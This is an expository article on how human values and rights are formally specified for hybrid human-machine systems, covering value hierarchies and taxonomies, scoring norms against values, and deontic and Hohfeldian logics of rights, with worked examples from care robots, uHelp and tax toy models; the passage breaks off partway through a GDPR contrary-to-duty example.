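# Formal specification of human values and rights in hybrid human-machine systems

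## What does it mean to specify values and rights formally?

Specifying human values and rights formally means stating what a system must, may or must not do to respect them, in a language with exact syntax and meaning. The language can be a logic, mathematics or a rule notation. It is formal if a fixed definition determines whether any given behaviour of the system satisfies a statement written in it. Software engineers have used such languages for decades, mostly for technical requirements such as when a lift door may open. Researchers in computer science, law and ethics are now trying to use them for privacy, fairness and consent.

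The systems in question are hybrid. A hybrid human-machine system is one whose behaviour results from the interaction of people and machines, and which people judge as a whole. A care robot and its user form such a system, and so do a benefits office and its software. For one class of them there is an exact definition. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, give that name to any system that meets six conditions:

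- It consists of a shared social space and the agents who act in it, with a boundary between inside and outside.
- The agents may be people or programs. Each decides by an internal model that the system cannot inspect, they have different motives, and any of them may fail to act as expected, through incompetence or ill will.
- The space changes through the agents' actions or through events that the system causes or admits.
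- Only actions that pass through the system's own technology have effects in it.
- Agents come and go, and nobody knows in advance which of them will be active.
- The space includes norms that the agents are supposed to follow.

In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza apply the idea to a traffic system that coordinates human drivers with self-driving cars, and to market platforms such as Uber and Airbnb.

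These conditions limit what a specification can contain. The system has no access to what people think, so a rule can refer only to what passes through the interface, such as a click or a payment. The designer also has to decide what happens when an agent breaks a rule, since agents may misbehave. The definition is narrow enough to exclude a care robot, which is hybrid only in the wider sense because much of what matters in the room where it works never passes through software.

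### Why the whole system counts

A hybrid system can violate a right even when every machine in it works as designed. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd et al., 2019) argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and that applying the word to a tool inside them is a category error. Its example is pretrial risk assessment. Software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge uses the score as a recommendation when deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. The software may come with a guarantee that racial disparity stays below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds, but judges follow the scores inconsistently.

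Software can meet a formal fairness guarantee while the court using it treats groups unequally. Suppose the software recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its disparity is zero. If a judge follows every detention recommendation in one group but only half of them in the other, 20 people are detained in the first group and 10 in the second. A specification that covers the court's decisions therefore has to include some model of the judge.

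The same problem arises less obviously in care work. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) discusses a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Engineers can test whether the robot raises patients at a safe angle and speed. When a human carer does the lifting, it also builds a relationship with the patient, which a ward could lose even if its robot passes every test. Patients who trust their carers are more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take their medication.

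Outsiders can be part of the system too. Noriega and colleagues describe how researchers collected the data of 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid and published them online. The data set left out real names, but readers could easily have linked the profiles to people. OkCupid had it taken down on copyright grounds, although copyright is not designed to protect intimacy, and it is unclear what say the users had. Noriega and colleagues use the term *hidden agency* for functions that users are not fully aware of and that an owner or a stranger can exploit, even if the designer never intended that use.

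Looking at the whole system makes the job harder, but it also gives designers more options. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020) argues for systems engineering because there are more ways to correct for an imperfect decision tool if one can also change what surrounds it. For example, a court that cannot improve its risk score can still change who sees the score or make it easier to appeal.

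### Value, norm, right and requirement

A value is something a person or group holds to be important. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, warns that this everyday sense needs care, because some people find it important to discriminate by race or gender, and that does not make discrimination morally valuable. Values are useful in a formal treatment because they rank things, although a ranking alone does not determine what anyone has to do. Noriega and Plaza assume that values determine preferences between states of the world, that they can conflict, and that their order of importance depends on context.

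A norm makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances. Osman and Sierra (2018), in *Responsible Technologies*, treat norms as the link between values and behaviour, and their example shows that values do not fully determine which norm a group adopts. The example uses uHelp, an app they tested with single parents in Barcelona, which helps members find trustworthy volunteers for everyday tasks. In an imagined episode, a school wants the identity card number of whoever collects a child, and a mother proposes adding these numbers to all profiles. Some members object on privacy grounds, while others support her for the children's security, and 55% rank security higher. The members settle on a norm that makes the number optional, but anyone who leaves it out receives no requests to collect children from school.

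A right is a position that a person holds in relation to others. If a patient has a right to erasure, the clinic owes her a duty to delete her data, and she can demand this or waive it. A norm that merely happens to benefit her gives her no such standing. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld sorted these positions into types, which logicians later formalised. Aizenberg and van den Hoven instead treat the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as expressions of dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, and set aside how courts interpret them. This lets designers go further than the law demands, but a court could still rule against a system designed this way.

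A requirement is a condition on a particular system that someone can test or prove. Most of the difficulty lies in turning values and rights into requirements.

### From privacy down to a requirement

Van de Poel uses a values hierarchy to translate values into design requirements. It is a diagram with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. Aizenberg and van den Hoven fill one in for privacy. In a given context, the people affected may take privacy to mean that individuals give informed consent to the processing of their data, that the data stay confidential, and that individuals can have them erased. Consent then becomes a positive opt-in, where the system processes no data without explicit permission. Confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data while they remain encrypted. For erasure, a testable requirement might be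 that 30 days after a request, no query to any of the system's databases returns the person's record. A tester can open a dummy account, ask for its deletion, wait and run the queries. The requirement does not cover copies that other companies already hold, and its author may not have noticed this gap.

Each item in the diagram exists *for the sake of* the one above it. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, or something that just enables it or removes an obstacle to it. None of these relations is deductive. Nobody can derive opt-in from privacy the way one derives a theorem from axioms, and in another context the same three norms may be insufficient or irrelevant. Aizenberg and van den Hoven consider the diagram useful because it organises arguments, so that a critic can point to the exact step they reject.

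One such step comes before any norm appears. Van de Poel calls it *conceptualising* a value, or saying what it means, and separates it from *specifying* the value. He finds at least three conceptions of informational privacy in the moral and legal literature. Competent teams that set out to protect privacy in a health app could therefore build different apps, depending on which conception they adopt. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app may collect more, but it needs an interface where users decide who gets which data and can change their minds. If privacy is contextual integrity, data should flow only as the norms of its setting allow, so medical data may go to a doctor but not to an employer, and someone has to establish those norms and build them into the app.

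Precise requirements at the bottom of the hierarchy can hide all this. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, translates animal welfare into a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. A listener asked whether someone who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his method does not cover it. The discussion also raised the difficulty that the method assigns requirements to components, while people can judge whether a value has been realised only at the level of the whole system. He left this partly open.

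### Checking a two-line rule

Suppose the team behind the health app settles on privacy as control and writes:

1. Send a person's data to a recipient only if the person has opted in to that recipient.
2. After a withdrawal, stop sending to that recipient within one hour.

This looks clear enough until someone formalises it. Does "has opted in" mean at some time in the past, or that the opt-in is still in force? On the second reading, a transfer ten minutes after a withdrawal breaks line 1, and the hour of grace in line 2 is worthless. Line 2 has a flaw of its own. Taken literally, it bars sending from one hour after the withdrawal until the end of time, so a patient who withdraws on Tuesday and opts in again on Wednesday can never get her results sent to her doctor. If the team decides that it wants no period of grace, one formula can replace both lines:

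$$\text{send}(p,r,t) \rightarrow \exists t' < t\,\big[\text{optin}(p,r,t') \wedge \neg\exists t''\,(t' < t'' \le t \wedge \text{withdraw}(p,r,t''))\big]$$

In words, if the app sends person $p$'s data to recipient $r$ at time $t$, then $p$ opted in to $r$ at some earlier time and has not withdrawn since.

Finding such faults is part of validation, which means checking that a specification is consistent and matches what its authors and stakeholders intend. Programs can do much of the consistency checking, but intent is harder to check. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which concerns code written by AI agents, identifies validation as the central bottleneck because only the user can say whether a specification is right. It proposes showing users something simpler than formulas, such as tests. The team could show patients a short history (opted in Monday, withdrew Tuesday, opted in again Wednesday,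 data sent Thursday) and ask whether the last step was acceptable. Validation is harder for values than for ordinary software, since there is rarely just one user to ask. In Noriega and Plaza's traffic system, the city, the residents and the builder all want safety, though they most likely mean different things by it, while the car makers want a system that is easy to comply with.

Verification checks whether the system, or a model of it, satisfies the specification, without relying on anyone's opinion. Here the team can search the app's logs for a transfer with no valid opt-in behind it, or try to prove that no possible sequence of events produces one. The logs cover only what has happened, while a proof covers everything the model can do but applies to the app only as far as the model is accurate.

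### Meeting the specification and missing the point

The app can pass verification and still violate its users' privacy. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the standard analysis of how this happens. What the customer wants, $R$, is a condition on the world around the machine. The specification, $S$, can mention only events and states that the machine shares with that world. The two connect through assumptions about the world, $E$:

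$$E, S \vdash R$$

If the assumptions are true and the machine satisfies its specification, the customer gets what they wanted. For the health app, $R$ is that data go only to recipients whom the patient has knowingly and freely chosen. $S$ is the formula above, where an opt-in is a tick in a box. $E$ must include the assumptions that the patient ticked the box herself, understood it and could have refused. These assumptions fail if a son sets up his mother's phone and ticks everything, or if the clinic refuses appointments to anyone who leaves a box empty. In both cases the logs contain no violations, but the patient has not given the consent that $R$ requires. The tick is a proxy, a measurable condition that stands in for a value, and the assumption linking it to that value was false.

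Engineers have seen this failure in cases that don't involve ethics. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) describes an aircraft whose reverse thrust should work only on the runway. Software cannot sense "on the runway", so the specification in his simplified version refers to pulses from the turning wheels. In 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire, killing two people. A false assumption about the wheels was a major factor, among several. Easterbrook also notes that assumptions can hold in one place and fail in another. Password protection that works in an office may fail in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

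Specifying a value can fail in a further way that Jackson's scheme does not catch, even when every assumption is true. Suppose a patient understands the box, feels no pressure, and opts in to sharing her medical records with her employer. Then $R$ holds. Her privacy is intact on the control conception, but it may well not be on the contextual conception. The fault, if there is one, is a mismatch between $R$ and the value. No proof can reveal it, because the value does not appear in the formula, so people can find it only by going back up the hierarchy and arguing about it.

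### Other ways to give a machine a norm

Designers can specify a norm as a formula. They can also write it in a natural-language document, for example "share medical information only as the patient would expect", and have a language model apply it. A third option is to train a model on cases that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, so that the model learns the norm as a pattern without anyone writing it as a sentence.

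The sentence about what patients expect covers situations that the opt-in formula omits, such as a paramedic treating an unconscious patient. But whether the system complied depends on who interprets "expect". A learned pattern may cover even more, including cases nobody thought to describe. Testers can only check it by trying more cases, and if the people who labeled the examples shared a prejudice, there is no written rule that would reveal it. The formula is the easiest of the three to check and the most likely to give no answer, or a wrong one, when something unforeseen happens.

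In practice people combine them. Osman and Sierra want communities to argue in ordinary language and software to translate the result into a formal code, test it for contradictions and enforce it. If the translation proves unreliable, they would use a restricted form of the language instead. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) records values as goals and turns them into SLEEC rules, a fixed format for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A program can then detect conflicts in the rules before anyone builds the system. The paper tries the method on a network of medical body sensors to show that it is feasible.

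All such work faces two questions. The first is how well people can state values and rights this exactly, given that every step from the value to the formal statement is open to dispute. The second is what should depend on the result: an engineer's test, a certificate that a product is lawful, or the decision on somebody's benefits.

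## How can a value be written so that a machine can compute with it?

To compute with a value, researchers break it down until they reach something a computer can count. For example, a computer cannot tell whether the members of a group treat each other fairly, but it can count how often each of them asks for help. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) break values down using a graph they call a value taxonomy. It resembles van de Poel's values hierarchy but also contains numbers, which let a program score how well somebody's behaviour fits a value.

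### Breaking fairness down

A value taxonomy has three parts, $V = (N, E, I)$:

- $N$ is a set of nodes. Some are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". The rest are properties, meaning conditions that a program can check.
- $E$ is a set of arrows that lead from general nodes to more specific ones and never run in a circle. A node can have several parents. "Equal treatment", for example, belongs under both "social justice" and "equality".
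- $I$ gives each node an importance or leaves it undefined. Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1, for something a person opposes, to 1, for utmost importance.

Properties may stand only at the bottom of the graph, and software can do nothing with a label that has no property below it.

Their running example is the volunteering app uHelp. When its developers discussed fairness with the single parents in Barcelona, the parents took it to mean balanced give and take, where nobody keeps asking for help without ever offering any. A community whose volunteers support older people rejected this, because its older members should feel free to ask without volunteering. For them, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy includes both meanings under "fairness", with balanced give and take below "reciprocity" and an even division of labour below "fair treatment". It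 also has a node for fitting rewards for harder tasks, but that node has no property yet.

Engineers have to write the properties behind the labels that the communities discuss. For give and take, Osman and d'Inverno consider two properties, both of them proxies. The first compares a member's requests with the number of times other members chose her to help. They imagine a community that starts with this property and finds that it blocks people who volunteer constantly but never get chosen. The second counts offers instead, which solves that problem, but a member could then earn credit without helping anyone, by offering only at hours when nobody needs help.

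Even a property this simple can go wrong on its way into a formula. In words, Osman and d'Inverno require that members not ask for more help than they volunteer. The condition they print is

$$p_1 := \frac{\#\text{requests}}{\#\text{offers}} > 1$$

which is true of people who ask *more* often than they offer. Their formula for the degree of satisfaction runs the same way, so someone who asks ten times and offers once does well, and someone who offers ten times and asks once does badly. Their conference paper, *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), contains the same inequality, and it survived a revision in February 2026. Turning the sign round fixes the property, and the general model is unaffected. Still, this is the kind of fault that validation exists to catch. One invented member history, shown to one single parent, would probably have been enough.

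### Where the weights come from

Few people will want to assign a number to every node, so a program calculates the missing ones using a coherence rule that each node's importance must be the average of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno base this rule on three requirements. The order of the children should not matter, a parent whose children all have the same importance should share it, and raising a child's importance should never lower the parent's. If the numbers people enter break the rule, the program reports an error and stops.

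The rule excludes some reasonable views. Suppose someone gives fairness an importance of 0.9, its reciprocity branch 0.9 and its other branch 0.1. The branches average 0.5, so the program rejects her answer. The rule also makes the importance of a value depend on how finely people divide it, since adding a minor branch lowers the average.

Osman and d'Inverno draw support from social psychology, especially Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz identified ten values that he considers universal, such as security, power and benevolence, and he asks people to rate values on a scale from −1 to 7. Like them, he computes the importance of a group of values as an average. Osman and d'Inverno adopt his general picture, in which values concern desirable ends or conduct, guide choices and differ in importance, but not his list of ten. In their fieldwork, firefighters in Costa Rica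 and in Catalonia held quite different values, so they prefer to ask the people concerned.

Psychology can at best reveal what people value. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim and Donaldson (2018) warn against the naturalistic fallacy, here meaning inferring what is right from facts about what people want or do. They argue for anchoring machines in concepts of intrinsic value. A taxonomy does not prevent the naturalistic fallacy, because a bigoted group could fill one in as coherently as any other group. Osman and d'Inverno hold that values always belong to somebody and that no universal taxonomy of fairness exists. On that view, a high score means only that behaviour fits the values of a particular person or group.

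Schwartz holds that reasoning about values should use their relative order, but a formula that multiplies by a value's importance needs a number for that importance. Osman and d'Inverno reply that people can supply an order and a program can translate it into numbers. But the program then has to add information that people didn't supply, namely how much more important one value is than another.

In their work with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, three doctors there agreed that justice came first, then avoiding harm, then the patient's autonomy, then beneficence, which means preventing harm and providing benefits. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 respect this ranking, and so do weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, but the two sets can favour different decisions. Suppose one decision fully satisfies justice and none of the other three, while an alternative fully satisfies those three and not justice. The alternative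 wins by 6 to 4 with the first set of weights, and the just decision wins by 10 to 6 with the second.

The hospital work shows that some professionals can state their values in a form the model accepts. The hospital had already adopted the four standard principles of medical ethics, and the discussions added cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life. Osman and d'Inverno say that software to give doctors feedback on their decisions and protocols is still in development. They do not report whether such feedback changes decisions or helps patients. Agreement among three doctors is weak evidence even for the ranking.

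### Scoring a small community

A community that adopts the general taxonomy sets its own weights for its own context. In Osman and d'Inverno's illustration, the community that supports older people gives the two give-and-take properties a weight of 0 and even division 0.9. The single parents come to like the idea of even division as well, and settle on 0.8 for balancing requests against offers and 0.7 for even division. The alignment of a person or group $e$ with the taxonomy in context $c$ is then

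$$A(e, V_c) = \frac{\sum_{p} I_c(p)\cdot sd(e,p)}{\text{number of properties}}$$

where $I_c(p)$ is the importance of property $p$ in that context and $sd(e,p)$ is the degree to which $e$'s behaviour satisfies it.

In March, an invented community consists of four parents, who each ask for help three times and offer it at least as often. Ana does six of the twelve tasks, Ben four, and Carla and Dan one each. By June, four older people have joined, who each ask for help three times and never offer it. The parents now ask twice each, offer help more often than they ask for it, and split the twenty tasks 6, 5, 5 and 4.

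The degree of satisfaction for give and take is the share of members who ask no more often than they offer. For even division, it is the share of tasks that could stay with the same parent if the four parents had to do equal amounts. Four of the twelve tasks in March would have to move to another parent, and one of the twenty in June. Each meaning has a weight of 1 when used alone, and the last row uses the single parents' revised weights.

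| Meaning of fairness | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced give and take | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Even division of work | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Both, weighted 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The community became less fair between March and June under one definition and fairer under the other, and the data cannot settle which definition is right. The members could also raise their June score from 0.50 to 0.95 by switching definitions, without anyone behaving differently, so a score is of little use without the taxonomy used to compute it.

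The combined score for March, 0.63, is oddly lower than the score on either meaning alone because the formula divides by the number of properties instead of their total weight. With these weights, even a perfect community gets only 0.75. The same problem appears in Osman and d'Inverno's worked example, where assumed weights of 1 and 0.5 and satisfaction of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.475. That figure also leaves out the third property in the taxonomy, which has no weight in this community. They describe hiding such properties as a way to make the graph easier to read, but the formula, read literally, includes the third property, which lowers the score to 0.32. Dividing by total weight would fix both problems.

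This model is supposed to handle changing values well. According to Van de Poel, new values can emerge, old ones can gain or lose relevance or importance, and people can revise what a value means or requires. Osman and d'Inverno answer that their graph can express all of these changes through new nodes or new weights. It can, but somebody has to notice the change and enter it, and Osman and d'Inverno leave the question of how software would obtain weights for a new context to future work. The old weights stay in force until somebody updates them, so an app that still enforced give and take in June would turn the older members away.

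### Getting people to agree on one meaning

The table treats the community as having one view of fairness at a time. In practice, Ana's taxonomy may differ from the group's. Osman and d'Inverno let individuals and collectives hold taxonomies and form beliefs about the taxonomies of others. Who decides for the collective depends on the case. A company might set the values of a care robot, an elected board might set those of a hospital, and the members of uHelp might vote on theirs. Lera-Leri and colleagues have a method for combining people's weights according to utilitarian or egalitarian principles, but merging whole taxonomies is an open problem. Impossibility results on combining preferences also limit what any method can achieve.

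Noriega and Plaza build the search for agreement into the design process. Their value engineering cycle has five tasks, which they illustrate with the city traffic system:

1. *Select.* The stakeholders agree on a list of labels, such as safety, sustainability and fluid traffic.
2. *Contextualise.* They work out which ends each label stands for here and what means could serve them. Safety might come down to accidents and traffic violations, and the means might include restricted zones or black boxes in self-driving cars.
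3. *Represent.* They turn the ends into something observable. It can be a critical state, which must always or never occur ("no gridlock, ever"), or a performance indicator with a target, such as the number of serious accidents.
4. *Instrument.* The designers build in what will promote the ends, including norms, information for drivers, new options for users, and software agents that the system itself controls.
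5. *Assess.* They check whether the system meets its ends, whether the means are worth their cost, and how satisfied each group of stakeholders is by its own values.

The cycle depends heavily on consensus, which Noriega and Plaza want at every stage and for as long as the system runs. They accept that failure to agree on the labels may mean giving up the system. It is also easier to agree on a label as broad as "safety" than on an indicator. The last task, assessment, partly compensates for this because it will record the residents' dislike of a system even if the system meets every agreed target.

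### Scoring a norm by its effects

Implementing a value usually means choosing norms, so a designer needs to know which norms promote it. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* says that researchers often assume a function that gives the degree to which each norm promotes each value, but seldom explain it mathematically. It identifies the work of Sierra and his colleagues as an exception.

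*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) treats a value as a set of preferences between states of the world. Someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state with equal pay to one without it. For each pair of states, a number between −1 and 1 expresses how much a person prefers the later state to the earlier one with respect to that value. Actions move the world from one state to another, and a norm changes which state an action leads to. For example, payday adds a worker's full salary to their money if there is no tax, but only 80% of it under a 20% tax.

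To score a norm, one follows the paths that the world can take once the norm is in force and averages the preference over all the steps:

$$\text{Algn}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \sum_{\text{steps}} \text{Prf}_v(\text{before}, \text{after})}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

A positive score means that under norm $n$ the world tends to move towards states that are better with respect to value $v$. There are usually far too many paths to follow them all, so the program samples some at random and cuts them off at a fixed length.

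In an invented economy, two workers each have 100 euros in savings, and one earns 100 a month while the other earns 50. Equality can be measured as the poorer worker's savings divided by the richer one's, and the preference for a step as the change in that ratio. After one payday without tax, the workers have 200 and 150 euros, so the ratio falls from 1 to 0.75 and the preference is −0.25. If a 20% tax takes 30 euros in total and each worker gets half of it back, they end with 195 and 155, and the preference is about −0.205. The preference is still negative with the tax, even though the tax helps equality. Its benefit shows in the difference of 0.045 between the two arrangements, and Sierra and colleagues define a measure of relative alignment for such comparisons.

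Because the preference here is a difference in some quantity, averaging it over the steps of a path cancels out every value of that quantity except the first and last. A norm that impoverishes one worker for years and then restores equality therefore gets the same score as one that keeps the two workers equal throughout. Sierra and colleagues suggest looking at how much the preferences vary along the path as well. They also concede that their formula gives all steps equal weight, although some are far more likely than others, and propose adding probabilities where people know them.

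### Searching for the best norms

Once a program can score norms, it can search for the best ones. Montes and Sierra (2022) describe a four-step method for this in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. The designer lists the variables that describe the state of the system, writes norms with adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate, and then defines a function for each value that captures what it means in this setting. Finally, an optimisation algorithm takes one value at a time and searches for the parameters that give the set of norms the highest alignment with that value.

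Montes and Sierra demonstrate the method on a simulated toy society that collects and redistributes taxes, considering two values first separately and then together. They assume that the agents cannot break the norms so that they do not have to model how agents decide whether to comply, though the method allows for more complicated agents. Such a simulation can show that the search finds norms that do well in the modelled society, but it is weak evidence about real taxpayers, who may work less, move away or cheat.

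In the two-worker economy, the result depends heavily on such assumptions. A program that searches for the best tax rate for equality returns 100%, because both workers then end up with 175 euros and nothing in the model makes them work less.

The choice of proxy matters just as much. Montes and Sierra leave it entirely to the designer, arguing that values are too abstract to evaluate directly, while concrete goals can be tested. To help the designer catch mistakes, they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result among its contributors. A norm's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the alignment, averaged over every possible order of introducing the norms.

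The Shapley values for the 20% tax reveal a flaw in the savings ratio. Collecting the tax without paying it back leaves the workers with 180 and 140 euros, which improves the ratio by 0.028. Redistribution alone changes nothing because there is no money to hand out, and the two norms together improve the ratio by 0.045. Averaging over both orders of adding the norms gives collection a Shapley value of about 0.036 and redistribution about 0.009. Collection therefore gets about four fifths of the credit, even though by itself it only makes both workers poorer. This gives a designer good reason to choose another measure of equality.

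### When values conflict

Suppose the two workers also value keeping what they earn, measured as the share of their pay left after tax. Moving from no tax to a 100% tax raises the savings ratio by 0.25 and lowers the share they keep by 1, so with equal weights the best tax rate is zero. If the designer instead measures equality as the share of the pay gap that the tax closes, equality rises by 1 over the same range and every tax rate scores the same. The meaning of "equal weights" therefore depends on the units the designer chooses.

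Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that judging values by consequences eventually requires them to put values on a common scale, though it doesn't commit them to any particular way of combining those values. They also note that the result can depend on whether one combines each person's values first or the group's views on each value first. Plain averages avoid this dependence by giving every value and every person equal weight, which is a moral choice. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses plain averages for both values and people.

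Other researchers try to keep the values separate for longer. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) object that earlier work aligned norms with one value at a time and ignored differences between agents, and they use evolutionary algorithms that pursue several objectives at once. Montes and Sierra measure compatibility, or how well norms tuned for one value serve the others, and they can also search for the most compatible norms. In the two-worker economy, a compatibility check would show that the ideal tax for equality leaves people none of their own pay. People still have to decide how much of one value to give up for the other.

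Some values do not seem open to trade-offs. Someone may hold, for example, that lying is unacceptable whatever good comes of it. Osman and d'Inverno reply that a property can apply to an action as well as to its outcome, so a taxonomy can include "nobody lies". In their weighted sum, however, that property is one term among several, and enough success on the others will outweigh it. Noriega and Plaza's critical states suit such values better, because a state that must never occur stays forbidden however good the indicators are.

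## How can a right be written in logic?

A right has a holder and binds someone else, whereas a ban on a state such as gridlock in Noriega and Plaza's traffic system has no particular holder. The basic logic of obligation cannot express who holds a right or whom it binds, so logicians have extended it in several steps.

### Obligation without people

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, $O$, to ordinary propositional logic. $Op$ means that it ought to be the case that $p$. Permission is the absence of a duty to the contrary, $\neg O\neg p$, and prohibition is $O\neg p$. The meaning of $O$ comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Some of them are ideal, and $Op$ is true if $p$ holds in every ideal world. The logic has two characteristic axioms:

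$$\text{K: } O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (Op \rightarrow Oq) \qquad\qquad \text{D: } \neg(Op \wedge O\neg p)$$

Axiom K lets us infer obligations from other obligations. Axiom D rules out conflicts between obligations, which amounts to assuming that there is always at least one ideal world.

Suppose a company operates a care robot that records video in a patient's home. If $p$ means that the video gets deleted, $Op$ doesn't specify who has to delete it or who may complain if nobody does.

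### Hohfeld's four pairs

Hohfeld, writing in the 1910s, thought that lawyers used the word "right" for at least four different things. He paired each of them with the position of the other party:

| The patient has a | The operator has a | Example |
|---|---|---|
| claim | duty | The operator must delete video from her bathroom, and owes this to her. |
| privilege | no-claim | She may switch the robot off at night, since she owes the operator no duty to leave it on. |
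| power | liability | By withdrawing consent, she puts the operator under a new duty to stop sending video to her daughter. |
| immunity | disability | The operator cannot cancel her claim to deletion by changing its terms of service. |

Each row describes one relation from both sides. The operator also holds positions against the patient, such as a claim that she pay the monthly fee.

A privilege does not oblige anyone to help its holder use it. The patient has a privilege to switch the robot off, but the operator need not put the switch within her reach unless she has a separate claim to that. Privileges also hold against particular people. In Hohfeld's example, a man who owns a salad promises one acquaintance never to eat it. He loses his privilege of eating it with respect to that acquaintance but keeps it with respect to everyone else.

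Permission and power are easy to confuse. Drawing on the logician David Makinson, Markovich explains in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (2019) that someone who acts without permission can expect a sanction, while someone who attempts a legal act without the power to do it achieves nothing. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) notes that in eFLINT, a rule language with separate constructs for the two, a person can have the power to do something without having permission. If a manager at the robot company tells a salesperson to accept no more patients and the salesperson signs another contract anyway, she breaks her instructions, but the contract may still bind the company.

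Statutes often use the same word for different legal positions. In Hungary, citizens have a right to know the asset declarations of members of parliament and local representatives. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, point out that members of parliament must publish theirs whether or not anyone asks, so citizens have a claim. A local representative must do so only after a citizen asks, so in that case the citizen's right is a power. Software that treated both rights as claims would wrongly report violations by local representatives whom nobody had asked.

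Many familiar rights combine several positions. Markovich and Roy's *A Logical Analysis of Freedom of Thought* treats that freedom as a privilege to hold beliefs, a claim that others not interfere, and an immunity against anyone imposing a duty to believe something. Writing the privilege as a formula showed that permission to believe something does not rule out a duty to believe it, because in standard deontic logic whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Markovich and Roy therefore add permission to disbelieve it and to suspend judgment. Their model also assumes that people believe every logical truth, with the unwanted result that nobody in it is free to suspend judgment about one.

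### Who must act, and towards whom?

The logicians Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl added an operator for agency. $E_aF$ means that agent $a$ sees to it that $F$. Let $F$ mean that the daughter receives the video, and let $a$ be the operator. Then $O\neg E_aF$ forbids the operator to bring this about, while $OE_a\neg F$ requires the operator to prevent it, even if a hacker is trying to send the video. Plain deontic logic has only $O\neg F$ for both. (Social choice theorists often model rights differently, by the moves a game leaves open to each player.)

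Kanger and Lindahl's formulas show who has a duty to act, but not to whom they owe it. Markovich adds the person who is owed the duty, so that $O_{x \to y}E_xF$ means that $x$ has a duty to $y$ to see to it that $F$. A right against everyone, such as a landowner's claim that people stay off the land, becomes a long conjunction with one such formula for every other person.

That still leaves open what it means to owe something to someone. Markovich answers by describing what follows when a duty-bearer fails:

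$$O_{x \to y}E_xF \;\leftrightarrow\; \Box\big(\neg E_xF \rightarrow \text{Claim}_y\,E_j\,E_x\,\text{Comp}(F)\big)$$

Here $\Box$ means "it is legally necessary that", $j$ stands for the courts, and $\text{Comp}(F)$ means that $y$ gets compensation for the lack of $F$. The operator owes the patient deletion if and only if, whenever it fails to delete, she has a claim against the courts that they make the operator compensate her. The courts' own duty needs enforcing too, so Markovich adds courts of appeal and stops the regress at the highest one.

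Makinson had suggested more simply that $x$ owes a duty to $y$ if $y$ has the power to sue when $x$ fails to fulfil it. But people can sue without having a claim, and then lose. Some people who do have claims, including small children and people who lack mental capacity, can't sue. This matters for care robots, since some of their users have dementia.

If $x$ has a power over $y$, then whenever $x$ performs the relevant legal act, $y$'s duties or powers change. For example, the operator's duties change when the patient signs a withdrawal form, but not when her neighbour signs it. Markovich concedes that her formula for this also admits trivial powers. If the operator already has to delete a video tonight, the patient can count as having a power to create that duty, although her act made no difference. Markovich also leaves "compensation" undefined, and her account covers only legal rights,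 so it excludes a patient's moral claim to kindness, which no court would enforce.

Adding time to a logic helps it represent powers, because exercising a power changes what people owe each other afterwards. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, approximate a power as the possibility of acting now so that a duty exists at the next moment. Possibility in their logic is physical, so the approximation fails for a paralysed patient who cannot press the "withdraw" button but still has the legal power to withdraw. For such cases they offer a conditional, which is true if the duty would follow from her pressing the button, whether or not she can. They prove that their logic is decidable, so an algorithm can in principle determine whether any formula in it is valid.

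### When someone has already broken the rule

Laws also contain rules for people who have already broken another rule. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and standard deontic logic handles them badly. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, found an example in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Applied to the robot's operator, it consists of three norms and a fact:

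- *Lawfulness.* The operator must process personal data lawfully.
- *Erasure.* If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- *Retention.* If it has processed data lawfully, it must not erase them.
- *Fact.* It has processed these data unlawfully.

Lawfulness and Erasure come from the GDPR, while Retention might come from a contract with the customer. Benzmüller and colleagues encoded the norms by hand, which avoids the separate problem of translating data protection law by machine. The four sentences seem perfectly consistent. Let $l$ mean that the operator processes the data lawfully and $e$ that it erases them:

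1. $O\,l$ (Lawfulness)
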